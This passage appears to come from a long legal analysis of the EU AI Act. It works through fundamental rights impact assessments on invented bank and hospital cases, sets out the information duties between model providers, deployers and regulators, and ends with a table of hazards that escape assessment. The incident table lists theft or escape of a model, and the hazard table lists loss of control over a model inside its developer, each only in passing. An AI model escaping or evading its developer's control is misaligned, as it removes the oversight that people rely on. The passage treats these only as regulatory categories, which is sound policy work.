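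Mantelero uses labels instead of numbers because assessors might be tempted to do meaningless arithmetic with numbers. If "low" were 1 and "very high" were 4, a near-certain but trivial harm would score 4 × 1 = 4, and a moderately likely, moderately serious harm would also score 2 × 2 = 4. The law gives no basis for treating these harms as equally bad.

He also refuses to average risks across rights, using credit scoring as his example. A low risk to one right cannot compensate for a high risk to another, because a bank's excellent data security does not help a person who suffers discrimination. Averages are also easy to manipulate, since an assessor could lower the overall score by adding rights that a credit-scoring tool hardly affects, such as freedom of assembly.

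### Measuring the harm at the bank

The bank tests the tool on last year's 40,000 applications before using it on anyone. It counts a refusal as wrongful if the applicant would have repaid the loan. This is hard to measure because someone who is refused a loan has no chance to repay it. The bank asks experienced underwriters to re-examine the files the tool would have refused, and doesn't show them the score or the applicant's place of birth.

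They find that the tool wrongly refuses 9 percent of applicants born outside the EU and 6 percent of the rest. The first group has 5,000 applicants a year, so the tool wrongly refuses 450 of them. At the 6 percent rate it would wrongly refuse 300, so the higher rate causes 150 extra wrongful refusals a year.

The underwriters sampled 2,000 applications from each group, which gives a margin of error of about 1.6 points on the difference. With 500 from each, the margin would have been about 3.3 points, larger than the gap, and the bank could have reported that it found no significant bias. An authority that reads "no significant difference" in a FRIA should therefore look for the sample size first.

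The other 2,400 wrongful refusals harm those applicants and the bank's profits, but no Charter right guarantees anyone a loan. The 150 may be indirect discrimination, because place of birth is closely linked to ethnic origin, one of the grounds on which Article 21 of the Charter prohibits discrimination.

A group average can hide worse treatment of people who belong to two disadvantaged groups at once. Lawyers call this problem intersectionality, and Lasek-Markey and Hogan analyse FRIAs with it in mind. Suppose 1,000 of the 5,000 applicants are women and the tool wrongly refuses 15 percent of them, against 7.5 percent of the men. The average is still 9 percent, but the rate for women is two and a half times the general rate. The bank will discover this only if it breaks down its figures further, and it will need more files to do so reliably.

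### Rating each right

The bank adopts the table below before it rates anything, so that nobody can adjust it later to get a convenient answer. It uses the table to combine probability with exposure, then gravity with effort, and finally the two results.

| | Low | Medium | High | Very high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Low** | Low | Low | Medium | Medium |
| **Medium** | Low | Medium | Medium | High |
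| **High** | Medium | Medium | High | Very high |
| **Very high** | Medium | High | Very high | Very high |

It then rates four rights.

| Right | Probability | Exposure | Gravity | Effort to overcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-discrimination | Very high | Very high | High | High | Very high |
| Effective remedy, as refusal letters give no reasons | High | Very high | Medium | Medium | High |
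| Protection of personal data | Low | Very high | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Private life, as bank statements can reveal illness or religion | Medium | High | Medium | Low | Low |

The rating for exposure to discrimination is open to dispute. The bank chose "very high" because all 5,000 applicants in the group face worse odds than other people. A colleague could choose "low" on the grounds that only 150 of them, or 3 percent, lose a loan because of the gap. With that change alone, the likelihood falls from very high to medium, and so does the final result.

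Here the bank's choice is better, because the right protects people from unequal treatment, and all 5,000 receive it. But the example shows how much can depend on one word in a form, so an assessor should write down what counts as being affected, and an authority should pay more attention to that explanation than to the label.

### Choosing measures and rating again

The underwriters trace the gap to credit history. The tool marks down anyone with fewer than three years of borrowing in the country, and many people born elsewhere have no local record even if they have paid their bills for decades.

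The bank itself cannot retrain the tool, so it first tries a measure it controls. A second loan officer reviews every refusal of an applicant with a short credit history, whatever the applicant's place of birth. The 3,000 reviews a year take 20 minutes each, or 1,000 hours in total. In a trial, they reduce wrongful refusals in the group from 9 to 7 percent and leave the general rate at about 6 percent. The tool would still cause 50 extra wrongful refusals a year.

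The bank also starts giving reasons for each refusal and a way to request a new decision. This lowers the effort a victim needs from high to medium, so the severity of discrimination falls to medium. The likelihood stays very high because the gap remains and still affects the whole group. The result is "high", which is unacceptable in Mantelero's view.

So the bank tells the software firm that it will not sign unless the tool can take rent and utility payments into account. With the new version, the rates are 6.2 percent in the group and 6 percent among everyone else. The bank lowers its rating of the probability of discrimination to "low", and the overall result becomes "medium".

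However, the new measure uses rent and utility records, which are personal data that the tool did not use before. The bank therefore has to rate data protection again, as well as the right that the measure was meant to protect. It decides to collect the records only from applicants with a short credit history and to delete them after deciding on the application.

The test also cannot show that the problem has disappeared. The measured gap is 0.2 points with a margin of error of about 1.5, so the true gap could be as large as 1.7 points, or 85 people a year. The bank therefore commits under element (f) to repeating the test every year with 4,000 files from each group, which reduces the margin of error to about one point. If the measured gap exceeds one point, the head of compliance must suspend the tool for applicants with short credit histories.

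### Whether anyone can score a right

Some lawyers will find this exercise offensive because a right is a legal claim, and the bank either discriminates against an applicant or does not. Telling her that her risk of discrimination is "medium" makes a violation sound like an acceptable part of doing business.

A deployer uses the ratings to decide which risks to address first, and a low rating does not permit it to violate a right. A bank with one compliance team and four threatened rights should start with the one it rated very high. Whether it treats an applicant lawfully depends instead on discrimination law and on whether any limit on her rights is necessary and proportionate. An applicant who proves that the bank refused her because of her origin wins her case, whatever the bank predicted in its FRIA.

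This works only if the bank asks the separate question. A company that stops looking for improvements once every label reads "medium" is treating the rating as permission to proceed. The objection is a fair criticism of the way many organisations would use such a table, but it does not defeat the method. To guard against this, the bank can write two conclusions for each right, one on priority and one on whether the remaining interference is lawful.

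A bank might also argue that its loan officers were worse than the tool. Suppose that before the bank bought the tool, the officers wrongly refused 10 percent of applicants born outside the EU and 6 percent of others. Even the first version of the tool would have been an improvement. This is a good reason to replace the old procedure quickly, but it doesn't justify keeping a three-point gap that the software firm was able to remove.

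### The Catalan template and tool

The Catalan data protection authority, APDCAT, was early to offer deployers a FRIA model they could fill in. It presented the model, with a guide and worked cases, in Barcelona on 28 January 2025, according to the Polytechnic University of Turin's *Policy impact & dissemination*. The model uses the method of Mantelero, who teaches at that university.

In October 2026 the authority released a free desktop program for Windows, macOS and Linux. The user rates four risk indicators for each affected right, according to *APDCAT releases free tool scoring AI impact on fundamental rights* (Rijo, 2026). A program like this prevents mistakes in combining the labels, but it cannot check whether the bank was right to choose "very high" for exposure, which was the decision that mattered.

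*Assessing the Impact of Artificial Intelligence Systems on Fundamental Rights* (Cosentini, Pollicino and colleagues, 2025) offers an alternative closer to banking, a method called FRIAct that combines a questionnaire with a risk matrix. The paper tries the method on a lending case called LoanLens. Deployers fill in dates and an exact count of uses, which makes it harder to answer element (b) vaguely.

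For a deployer that also handles personal data, the *DPIA-FRIA Model Template* combines a FRIA with a data protection impact assessment (DPIA). The template comes from DPD en xarxa, a Catalan network of data protection officers.

| Instrument | What it contains | Use to a bank |
|---|---|---|
| The Commission's template | Questions that follow the six elements | The form it must submit, once final |
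| Mantelero's method | Separate ratings for each right, then measures and new ratings | The reasoning behind element (d) |
| The Catalan program | Four indicators for each affected right | A record of the ratings |
| FRIAct | A questionnaire and a matrix, with a lending case | A worked case to compare with its own |
| DPD en xarxa's template | A DPIA and a FRIA in one 64-page form | A way to describe the tool only once |

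### Combining the FRIA with a DPIA

The bank will almost certainly need a DPIA as well, because EU data protection law requires one for automated evaluations of people that lead to important decisions about them. Under Article 27(4) as adopted in 2024, if the DPIA already meets one of the obligations in Article 27, the FRIA "shall complement" the DPIA. Published versions of Article 27(4) differ, and some guides predate the Omnibus, so a deployer should use the wording in the current consolidated text.

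"Complement" means that the bank can reuse material from the DPIA but must still carry out the FRIA. It can copy the description of the lending process, the categories of applicants and much of the data protection analysis. It usually has to produce the ratings for discrimination and effective remedy separately, because DPIAs rarely look beyond data protection, as Mantelero found.

The two assessments also differ in who sees them. The bank must notify the market surveillance authority of every FRIA, but it has to consult the data protection authority about a DPIA only if a high risk would remain despite the bank's measures to reduce it. A bank that keeps both in one document should make sure the part on rights makes sense by itself.

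A combined form has the clear advantage of covering consultation with the people concerned, which Article 27 does not require. Data protection law requires organisations to seek these people's views where appropriate, and the DPD en xarxa template has a section for them. The disadvantage is that data protection can crowd out the other rights. In the 64-page template, the DPIA runs from page 20 to at least page 38, and a tired assessor may give the other rights too little attention.

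### How well organisations assess rights

The best evidence comes from FRA's *Assessing high-risk artificial intelligence* (2025). FRA interviewed developers, sellers and users of AI, as well as experts. Agence Europe's *European Union Agency for Fundamental Rights calls for better assessment of impact* reports 38 interviews in Germany, Ireland, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden. FRA also gathered the views of people whose rights such systems could affect.

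FRA found that many of the organisations did not know how to assess risks to rights systematically and had little awareness of the range of rights at stake. The study is small and cannot show how common the problem is. *Assessing high-risk artificial intelligence* (van der Have, 2025) explains that the fieldwork took place in 2024, while the AI Act was being adopted and people were unsure what it would require. The study covered asylum, education, employment, law enforcement and public benefits, but not credit scoring. Banks may do better because they have long experience of modelling risk, although they have mostly modelled risks to themselves.

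The Catalan pilots show that organisations can complete a FRIA with help. The four published cases concern predicting which students will drop out, managing staff, medical imaging for cancer treatment, and a voice assistant for older people. They are useful models to copy but weak evidence that the method works, because four cases are too few to show how ordinary deployers would manage without support. LoanLens is also weak evidence, because it is a single case that the method's own designers worked through. A better test would give the same system to several independent teams and compare their ratings. If one team rated discrimination "medium" and another "very high", as could easily happen with the bank's exposure rating, the labels would be of little use to an authority comparing deployers.

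The narrow focus on privacy that FRA and Mantelero describe is easy to spot in a finished FRIA because the data protection section runs to many pages, while every other right gets one sentence and a rating of "low". A bank can prevent this by having someone who knows the subject assess each right, such as a lawyer who specialises in discrimination, instead of leaving them all to the data protection officer.

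Many assessors also never speak to the people they are writing about. The Spanish consumer federation CECU's *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the AI Act* (2025) criticises the article's minimal procedural safeguards and calls for active participation. The Act's recitals only suggest that deployers could involve representatives of affected groups. According to the Polytechnic University of Turin's *FRA Expert Meeting on Assessing High-Risk AI* (2025), Mantelero instead stressed at an expert meeting in October 2024 that the assessment should be expert-based.

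The bank needs both. It cannot expect applicants to know how to test for indirect discrimination. But by talking to a few people who had recently moved to the country, it would have learned of the problem with credit histories long before the underwriters had read thousands of files.

The most damaging mistake is to fill in the form after the bank has bought the tool, because the assessor's real task is then to justify the purchase. An authority can often detect this by comparing the dates of the FRIA and the contract, and by checking what changed between the first draft and the final version. If the bank cannot name one thing it altered, refused or postponed because of the assessment, it probably wrote the assessment only to have one on file. These checks take staff, and FRA (2025) urges the EU and its member states to give oversight authorities enough money, people and technical support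 to do the work.

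## What providers, deployers and regulators tell one another

A private hospital wants to screen nurses' applications with a tool that a software firm has built on Orrin 2. The hospital provides a public service, so it must carry out a FRIA, and under element (d) it must consider what the firm has told it about the tool. It needs to know whether the model rates equally qualified people differently by sex or origin. Orrin knows part of the answer, because it swapped the names on 10,000 CVs before release. Nothing in the Act guarantees that the hospital will ever hear about that test. *All figures for the hospital are invented.*

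### From the model's developer to the software firm

Article 53(1)(b) requires the provider of a general-purpose model to give downstream providers enough information to understand the model's capabilities and limitations and to meet their own duties under the Act. *Annex XII* sets out the minimum. Orrin must tell the software firm the model's intended tasks, licence, acceptable use policy, architecture and number of parameters, and how to connect the model to other software. It must also tell the firm what kind of data it used, where the data came from and how it curated the data. The list doesn't include test results, so Orrin could supply every item without mentioning discrimination.

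Annex XI, which lists what a developer must document for the AI Office, includes methods for detecting identifiable biases in the training data. The legislators evidently considered bias but left it out of the minimum information that developers must give downstream providers.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models, Transparency Chapter* (2025) includes a form that developers can use to inform both authorities and downstream providers. Ticks beside each item show whether it is for the AI Office, national authorities or downstream providers. Downstream providers should get their items without asking, while the authorities have to request theirs. The main steps of training and the reasons for key design choices are only for the authorities. Annex XII requires developers to give downstream providers the number of parameters, but the form gives them only a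 range, such as 100 to 500 billion.

Signatories also agree to give the firm additional information on request, normally within 14 days, if the firm needs it to understand the model's capabilities and limitations and to comply with the Act. They may still protect trade secrets, but Orrin would struggle to argue that the size of a gap between two groups is one. The firm's case will be stronger from 2 December 2027, when Article 10 will require it to examine its own data for bias. Even then, Orrin only has to share information it already has, so the firm cannot use this measure to make Orrin start testing for discrimination.

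From the same date, Article 25(4) will require the firm and Orrin to have a written agreement on the information, technical access and other help that the firm needs to comply. The Omnibus added AI models to this rule by name and made breaches punishable by fines. A small firm cannot negotiate much with a leading developer, but the fines give the developer a reason to put adequate terms in its standard contract.

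Article 53(2) exempts developers of open models from the documentation duties unless the model carries systemic risk. Article 25(4) also exempts open-source suppliers from its written agreement requirement, but expressly excludes general-purpose models from that exemption. A firm that downloads a small open model therefore seems to need a written agreement with a developer that may not know the firm exists.

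### From the software firm to the deployer

Article 13 requires the software firm to supply instructions for using the tool. This duty starts on 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 13*. The instructions must cover the tool's accuracy, known circumstances in which it could threaten people's rights, and human oversight. They must also give its performance for the specific groups on whom the hospital will use it, but only "when appropriate". A recruitment tool should nearly always meet that condition. If the hospital receives only an overall accuracy figure, it should ask the firm why it left out the breakdown.

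Article 13 does not expressly require the firm to name the model inside the tool or pass on what Orrin has told it. On a literal reading of Article 111(2), a tool already on the market by December 2027 needs no Article 13 instructions unless its design changes significantly.

The hospital has no right to see Orrin's Model Report either. Under the Code (Samwald et al.), signatories must send the full report to the AI Office by the day of release, or up to 15 business days later if they act in good faith and provide an interim version. They must publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. The summary must describe the results and safeguards in general terms, but the company may remove commercial secrets and anything that would weaken its safeguards.

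A company does not have to publish a summary for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. The same status can also exempt the model from outside testing, so the public may get the least information about models that have had little outside scrutiny.

| Information | AI Office | National authority | Software firm | Hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended uses of the model, and the type and source of its training data | On request | On request, through the AI Office | Yes | Whatever the firm passes on |
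| Main choices made in training the model | On request | On request, through the AI Office | No | No |
| Full Model Report | Yes | Only parts that the AI Office considers relevant to an investigation | No | No |
| Published summary of the Model Report | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The finished tool's performance for particular groups | If it supervises the tool | On request | Yes, if the firm has measured it | "When appropriate" |

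### Reporting problems back up the chain

The hospital will see failures that neither the firm nor Orrin could have predicted. Article 26 requires the hospital to monitor the tool. If it has reason to think the tool is dangerous even when staff follow the instructions, it must stop using the tool and tell the firm and the market surveillance authority. The firm needs its own monitoring plan, and the Commission must publish guidance and a template for such plans by 2 September 2027.

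More serious failures are reported under two separate regimes, Article 73 for high-risk systems and Article 55(1)(c) for models with systemic risk. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025) summarises the Commission's draft guidance on Article 73, which does not cover models. The Code provides the details for models.

| | High-risk systems (Article 73) | Models with systemic risk (Article 55 and the Code) |
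|---|---|---|
| Who reports | The system's provider, or the deployer if it cannot reach the provider | The model's provider |
| Who receives the report | The authority in the country where the incident happened | The AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Within 2 days | Within 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft or escape of the model | Not a category of its own | Within 5 days |
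| Death | Within 10 days | Within 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment | Within 15 days | Within 15 days |
| Breach of laws that protect fundamental rights | Within 15 days, or 2 if it is a widespread infringement across several countries | Within 15 days |

The two regimes differ most on rights. Under the draft guidance for Article 73, a breach of rights must be reported only if it is serious and affects many people. Examples include a recruitment system that excludes candidates because of their ethnicity or gender, and a credit-scoring system that excludes people by name or neighbourhood. A tool that recommends foreign-sounding names slightly less often excludes nobody outright, so a firm could argue that it has nothing to report, especially if each customer saw only a few cases.

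The Code sets no minimum number of victims, so if a court found that one employer had discriminated and Orrin learned that its model was involved, Orrin would probably have to report it. Orrin therefore has the lower reporting threshold even though it is the company furthest from the applicants, but it may never learn of the incident. According to the draft guidance, the hospital must tell the firm about a serious incident within 24 hours. The firm must tell the authority, but Article 73 does not require anyone to tell Orrin. The Code only asks signatories to make it easy for downstream providers and users to report incidents to them.

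The authority must notify the Commission of every serious incident, so the AI Office could tell Orrin about it or ask Orrin for an explanation. This depends on someone at the Commission noticing which model the tool used. An incident form should therefore name the model and its version, even if the firm thinks its own software was at fault.

Before informing the authority, the firm also may not alter the tool in a way that could affect a later investigation. That is hard to guarantee when the model runs on Orrin's servers, because Orrin might replace it with a new version the following week without knowing that anything has happened. The firm should therefore have a contractual right to keep the old version available for testing.

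For now, only the regime for models has practical effect. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) gives August 2026 as the expected start date for Article 73. The Omnibus did not change that date, but it postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk, so Article 73 probably covers no Annex III system until 2 December 2027.

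### Who supervises whom

The AI Office supervises general-purpose models, and national market surveillance authorities supervise most AI systems. Equality bodies, data protection authorities and other public bodies that enforce fundamental rights can obtain documents under Article 77. Under the Omnibus, they must request these documents from the market surveillance authority, which must get them from the provider or deployer if necessary. These bodies keep any power they have under other laws to ask a company directly.

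If the tool rejects a nurse and she complains to her country's equality body, that body can ask the market surveillance authority for the hospital's FRIA and the firm's technical documents. If these do not settle the matter, Article 77(3) lets the body ask the authority to arrange a test of the tool. This may be its most valuable power, because a test can provide information that nobody has written down.

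If the authority cannot finish its investigation without information about Orrin 2, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 75* allows it to send the AI Office a reasoned request, after making "all appropriate efforts" to get the information elsewhere. The AI Office must supply whatever it considers relevant within 30 days. Orrin's CV test could then reach the country where the nurse applied, but only after a complaint and a stalled investigation. Confidentiality rules would still limit what the authority could tell the hospital.

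The AI Office now has exclusive power to supervise an AI system when the same company, or another company in its group, makes the underlying model. It also supervises AI systems built into very large online platforms and search engines. As Cooley explains, national authorities keep their role in sectors including law enforcement, border management, the courts and finance. They also keep supervising AI in critical infrastructure and in regulated products such as medical devices.

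If Orrin sold its own recruitment tool, the AI Office would therefore supervise Orrin for both the model and the tool. This would be an advantage because the office could compare the Model Report it holds with the tool's documents. But the hospital would remain under national supervision and would still send its FRIA to the national authority. A national authority that suspected Orrin of breaking the rules could ask the AI Office to act, but might wait up to four months to hear whether the office would do so.

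Incident reports about Orrin's tool would go to the AI Office, which must forward the relevant information to the authority in the country where Orrin or its legal representative is based. If that country were Ireland and the hospital were in Portugal, only the Irish authority would get the information automatically. The hospital's own duty to report serious incidents partly makes up for this.

### The first requests and the reporting channels

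On 2 August 2026 the Commission, acting through the AI Office, gained the power to demand information from model providers, examine their models, order corrections and impose fines (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers, writes that the requests were titled "Simple request for information" but were less simple than the title suggested. He says the AI Office's approach had been very cooperative before August, and he reads the requests as a sign that it expects companies to have their documentation ready.

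The Commission's later questions to OpenAI and Anthropic concern particular events. Uuk reports that the Commission wants to know how many safety incidents there were, where they affected the EU, and how the companies have since changed their risk assessments and security. The questions suggest that whatever the Commission had already received was not enough to judge the consequences, though they do not prove that the companies failed to report anything.

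The AI Office also runs three channels for reporting problems. Anyone can use the European Commission's *AI Act Complaint Tool*, but only for systems that the AI Office alone supervises, and it does not accept complaints about model providers' duties. Those go through a second channel, which is open only to downstream providers and is described in the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). Neither channel is anonymous, so a firm that depends on Orrin's model may hesitate to complain about it.

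The rejected nurse could complain to her national authority about the software firm's tool, or to the AI Office if Orrin had made the tool itself. Neither she nor the hospital could use these channels to complain that Orrin had assessed its model badly.

Orrin's own staff have a better option in the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. It accepts anonymous reports from people with a professional connection to a provider, including contractors and shareholders as well as employees (Pingen, 2026, *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*), and lets them answer follow-up questions without giving their names. The tool opened in late November 2025, but legal protection against retaliation would start only in August 2026, according to Digital Watch's *EU unveils AI whistleblower tool*. An engineer who knew that Orrin had hidden a bad test result could now report it with that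 protection.

### Getting an answer about sex and origin

The hospital's question may go unanswered because Annex XII does not require Orrin to give its result to the software firm. The AI Office receives that result in the Model Report if Orrin treated discrimination as a systemic risk. Even if the firm gets the result, it might not pass it on to the hospital if it decides that figures for separate groups are not "appropriate".

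Even if the hospital had Orrin's figure and it was good, the tool would still need testing. Orrin tested its model on CVs in general, while the hospital will use a finished tool on nurses' CVs, with the firm's instructions to the model and perhaps in another language. The figure would mainly help the hospital decide where to look for problems. A bad result would be a reason to test the tool before signing anything.

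The hospital can ask the firm to agree to the following in the contract:

- to provide test results for the whole tool by sex and origin, with sample sizes and the languages tested;
- to name the model and its version, and give 30 days' notice before replacing it;
- to ask Orrin for its bias results and pass on the answer, or the refusal;
- to allow the hospital to run its own tests in bulk, which standard terms may forbid;
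- to report discrimination that other customers have found in the same tool.

A firm may refuse to provide the last item because of its duties to other customers, but it can usually describe the fault without naming anyone. The right to test matters most, because the hospital can use it even if everybody else refuses to answer.

To test the tool, the hospital removes the identifying details from 1,500 old applications and repeats Orrin's name-swap test on them. The tool recommends 45 applicants only under the native-sounding name and 15 only under the foreign-sounding one. The gap is 30 in 1,500, or 2 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 1 point. Comparing the same CV under both names is more precise than comparing two groups of people, whose qualifications also differ.

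Language models can give different answers to the same CV, so the hospital should also submit some CVs twice unchanged. Random variation would change about as many decisions in one direction as in the other, so it is very unlikely to explain a split of 45 to 15. The hospital can repeat the test with men's and women's names.

The hospital does not need to know any real applicant's ethnic origin for this. If it later wants to check real decisions, it will need that information, which EU law treats as especially sensitive. Article 4a, which the Omnibus added, lets deployers use sensitive data to detect and correct bias when this is strictly necessary and other data, such as invented CVs, would not be enough. The hospital may not give the data to anyone else, so it has to run the check itself and send the firm only the results. Article 4a does not oblige a deployer to check for bias, so the hospital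 can choose not to use the data.

The firm might respond to the 2-point gap by deleting names from the model's input. The name test would then show no gap, even if the model still gave people lower scores for a foreign degree or a career break to raise children. To check for this, the hospital would have to rerun the test, changing those details instead of names and keeping the qualifications equivalent.

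## Testing whether a hazard escapes both assessments

The hospital that screens nurses' applications will at least have to carry out a FRIA. A supermarket that buys the same recruitment tool will not, and the developer of the model inside it may have concluded that discrimination is not a systemic risk. Bias against the supermarket's applicants would then escape both assessments. Four questions show whether this happens to a particular hazard:

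1. Does the model have systemic-risk status?
2. Would its provider have to treat this hazard as systemic?
3. Is the use high-risk?
4. Does this deployer owe a FRIA now?

The model assessment covers a hazard only if the answers to questions 1 and 2 are both yes, and the FRIA covers it only if the answers to questions 3 and 4 are both yes. A hazard therefore escapes both assessments if at least one answer in each pair is no.

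The answer to question 4 is currently always no, because nobody has to carry out a FRIA until 2 December 2027. An assessor can check whether the timetable is the only reason by asking the question again for a later date. A bank that scores loan applicants with a newly released tool will have to carry out a FRIA by then, so its use falls outside the FRIA requirement now only because of the timetable. For the six hazards below, the answer is still no at the later date.

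| Hazard | 1. Systemic-risk model? | 2. Must the provider treat it as systemic? | 3. High-risk use? | 4. FRIA owed now? | Causes of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False statements by a consumer chatbot | Yes, for the leading chatbots | Probably not | Usually not | No | Definition of systemic risk; Annex III |
| Emotional dependence on a companion chatbot | Only if the app uses such a model | Uncertain | No, unless it reads emotions from voice or face | No | Definition of systemic risk; Annex III |
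| Biased CV screening by a private employer | Only if the tool contains such a model | Depends on the evidence | Yes | No | Definition of systemic risk; list of deployers |
| Help with biological weapons from the protein model ESM3 | No | It would, if the model had the status | No | No | Definition of a general-purpose model; Annex III |
| Loss of control over a model inside its developer | Disputed | Yes, if the Act applies | Usually not | No | Research exemption; Annex III |
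| Environmental damage | Yes, for the largest models | Uncertain | No | No | Definition of systemic risk; Annex III |

*All figures for Orrin, the supermarket and the weapons calculation are invented.*

### False statements by a consumer chatbot

Chatbots sometimes present invented information as fact, which researchers call hallucination. Hacker and colleagues mention a case in which ChatGPT falsely linked a Norwegian man to the murder of children. They also report that Chelli and colleagues (2024) measured hallucination rates of 40 percent for GPT-3.5 and 29 percent for GPT-4. Magesh and colleagues (2025) measured rates of 17 and 33 percent for legal research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters. All these products have changed since, so the figures show that the problem was serious but not how common it is today.

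Larger and newer models have generally hallucinated less, which weakens the case for calling hallucination a systemic risk. On the best-supported reading of the Act's definition, a risk is systemic only if it is significantly higher in the most advanced models than in others.

A provider cannot assess the risk from error rates alone, because it also depends on what people do with false answers. Suppose Orrin 1 answers 20 in 100 medical questions wrongly, and users act on one in ten of those wrong answers. That makes 2 harmful decisions per 100 questions. Orrin 2 gets only 8 in 100 wrong, but it writes more convincingly and cites sources that look real, so users act on half of its wrong answers. That makes 4 harmful decisions per 100 questions, twice as many as with Orrin 1, even though the error rate is less than half as high.

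Hacker and colleagues consider this argument possible but call it "a narrow road" at best. They also say the Code recognises hallucination as a potential systemic risk. That reading is generous, because the appendix they cite lists hallucination only as a tendency that might give rise to such a risk. A provider that measured how often people act on false answers and found no increase could fairly leave hallucination out.

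Annex III does not list answering general questions as a high-risk use, and a person who asks a chatbot about their own medication is not a deployer, because the definition excludes private use. Article 9 applies only if the chatbot is high-risk, for instance because a firm has built it into a tool for judging benefit claims. That firm must address false statements in its risk management. The same false statement to a patient at home falls outside Article 9 if the chatbot's provider has consistently excluded high-risk uses.

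### Emotional dependence on a companion chatbot

In the United States, parents have sued Character.AI and OpenAI over the suicides of teenagers who had confided in chatbots for months. The lawsuits do not prove that chatbots caused the deaths, and it is still unclear how common harmful dependence on chatbots is. In the EU, Uuk reports that the AI Act's Advisory Forum, which represents commercial and non-commercial interests, considered AI companions in November 2026 only as a possible topic for its future work.

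Many companion apps could run on models well below the frontier, for which no model assessment exists. If an app uses a model with systemic risk, the model's provider has to assess harmful manipulation. That assessment may cover an app whose owner has trained it to plead with users whenever they try to leave, because the owner is deliberately distorting users' behaviour. But users can also become dependent, without anyone manipulating them, on a chatbot that is simply kind and always available.

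The assessment can cover that kind of dependence only if the provider identifies it in its own search for risks, which has to cover public health. Dependence is more likely than hallucination to meet the definition, because newer models remember earlier conversations and speak more naturally, so users may well become more attached to them. Orrin could test this by giving one group of volunteers Orrin 1 and another Orrin 2 for three months, then comparing how many in each group find it hard to stop using it. Without such a test, a provider has little basis for answering question 2 either way.

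The Commission can add uses to the Annex III list only within the list's eight existing areas, so it probably could not add ordinary companion chatbots without new legislation. For now, Article 9 applies only to companion chatbots with a listed function, such as emotion recognition.

### Biased CV screening by a private employer

Hacker and colleagues cite a study of hiring discrimination by language models (An, Acquaye and colleagues, 2024) as evidence that explicit bias remained a problem in the latest models. They also cite *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2025), whose title describes the difficulty. Both studies tested models, so they cannot show how many real applicants have lost a job because of a model.

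The answer to question 2 depends on whether the model spread because of its advanced abilities, as Orrin 2 did, or only because it was cheap.

CV screening is on the Annex III list, so the gap in the assessment of uses arises because only a few kinds of deployers must carry out a fundamental rights assessment. If a public hospital used the same tool, it would be covered, and the only cause of a gap would be the date on which the duty starts to apply.

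Article 9 will help the supermarket's applicants more than it helps the users of a consumer chatbot, because the software firm will have to look for bias in its tool and reduce it. But the harm also depends on how the supermarket uses the scores. Suppose the tool scores applicants out of 100, with a standard deviation of 10 points, and rates people with foreign-sounding names 1 point lower on average. If the supermarket interviews everyone who scores above the average for other applicants, it interviews 50 percent of those others and 46 percent of people with foreign-sounding names. If it keeps the same tool but raises the cutoff so that it interviews only 2 percent of the others, it interviews about 1.6 percent of people with foreign-sounding names, which makes their chance of an interview more than a fifth lower.

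The software firm can warn its customers about this, but only the supermarket knows what threshold it has set. The supermarket would have had to record that threshold in a FRIA.

### A biological model outside the classification

ESM3 is a model for designing proteins. Given partial information about a protein's amino acid sequence, three-dimensional shape and biological function, it can fill in the rest. The smallest version, with 1.4 billion parameters, is free to download. Two larger versions run only on the developer's servers, behind safety filters.

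The same ability can help design a vaccine or, possibly, a weapon. In *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) divide a biological attack into seven steps, from forming the intention to releasing the agent, and judge that ESM3 could make four of them easier.

Several small improvements could together make an attack much more likely to succeed. If an attacker has a 50 percent chance of completing each of seven steps, the chance of completing all of them is 0.5⁷, or 0.8 percent. If a tool raises the chance to 70 percent for four of the steps, the overall chance becomes 0.7⁴ × 0.5³, or 3 percent, nearly four times as high. But if one of the other three steps has only a 1 percent chance of success, the same tool raises the overall chance from about 1 in 6,400 to 1 in 1,700. The proportional increase is the same, but a successful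 attack remains very unlikely.

Peppin and colleagues (2025) think current biological tools are unlikely to add to the real-world risk, while other researchers expect AI to help attackers significantly. Qureshi and colleagues base their ratings on ESM3's documentation and acknowledge that the ratings are subjective. The evidence therefore suggests a plausible danger, but does not show that harm has already happened.

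If ESM3 had systemic-risk status, question 2 would be easy to answer, because every signatory of the Code has to assess the risk of biological weapons. To have that status, ESM3 must first count as a general-purpose model, but it fails the language criterion in the Commission's guidelines. The Commission uses this criterion because, in its view, language lets a model communicate, store knowledge and reason more widely than any other kind of output. The guidelines also exclude models built only to simulate physical systems.

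Qureshi and colleagues reply that the Act itself has no such language requirement. Recital 98 suggests that a model with at least a billion parameters, trained by self-supervision on a large amount of data, should count as general, and the smallest ESM3 model has 1.4 billion. They also point out that Annex XIII mentions biological sequences among the inputs and outputs the Commission should consider. The recital is the stronger argument, because the annex would also fit a language model that handles protein sequences and so does not show that legislators meant to include models limited to biology.

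The paper's training compute figure for the smallest version, 1.07 × 10²⁴ operations, needs correcting. It would put that version above the Commission's threshold for general-purpose models. But by the usual approximation, training 1.4 billion parameters once on the reported 771 billion tokens takes 6 × 1.4 × 10⁹ × 7.71 × 10¹¹, or about 6.5 × 10²¹ operations. The larger figure probably belongs to the version with 98 billion parameters. The smallest version, which anyone can download, would then fall below the compute threshold as well as failing the language criterion.

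The Commission could still designate ESM3, since neither threshold is binding. It would first have to decide that the model is general-purpose, and then that its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. Qureshi and colleagues regard designation as the easiest short-term remedy, but they also want the Commission to revise the guidelines, because otherwise developers of similar models could not tell which rules applied to them. Protein design is not on the Annex III list, so neither Article 9 nor the FRIA applies.

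### Models that stay inside their developer

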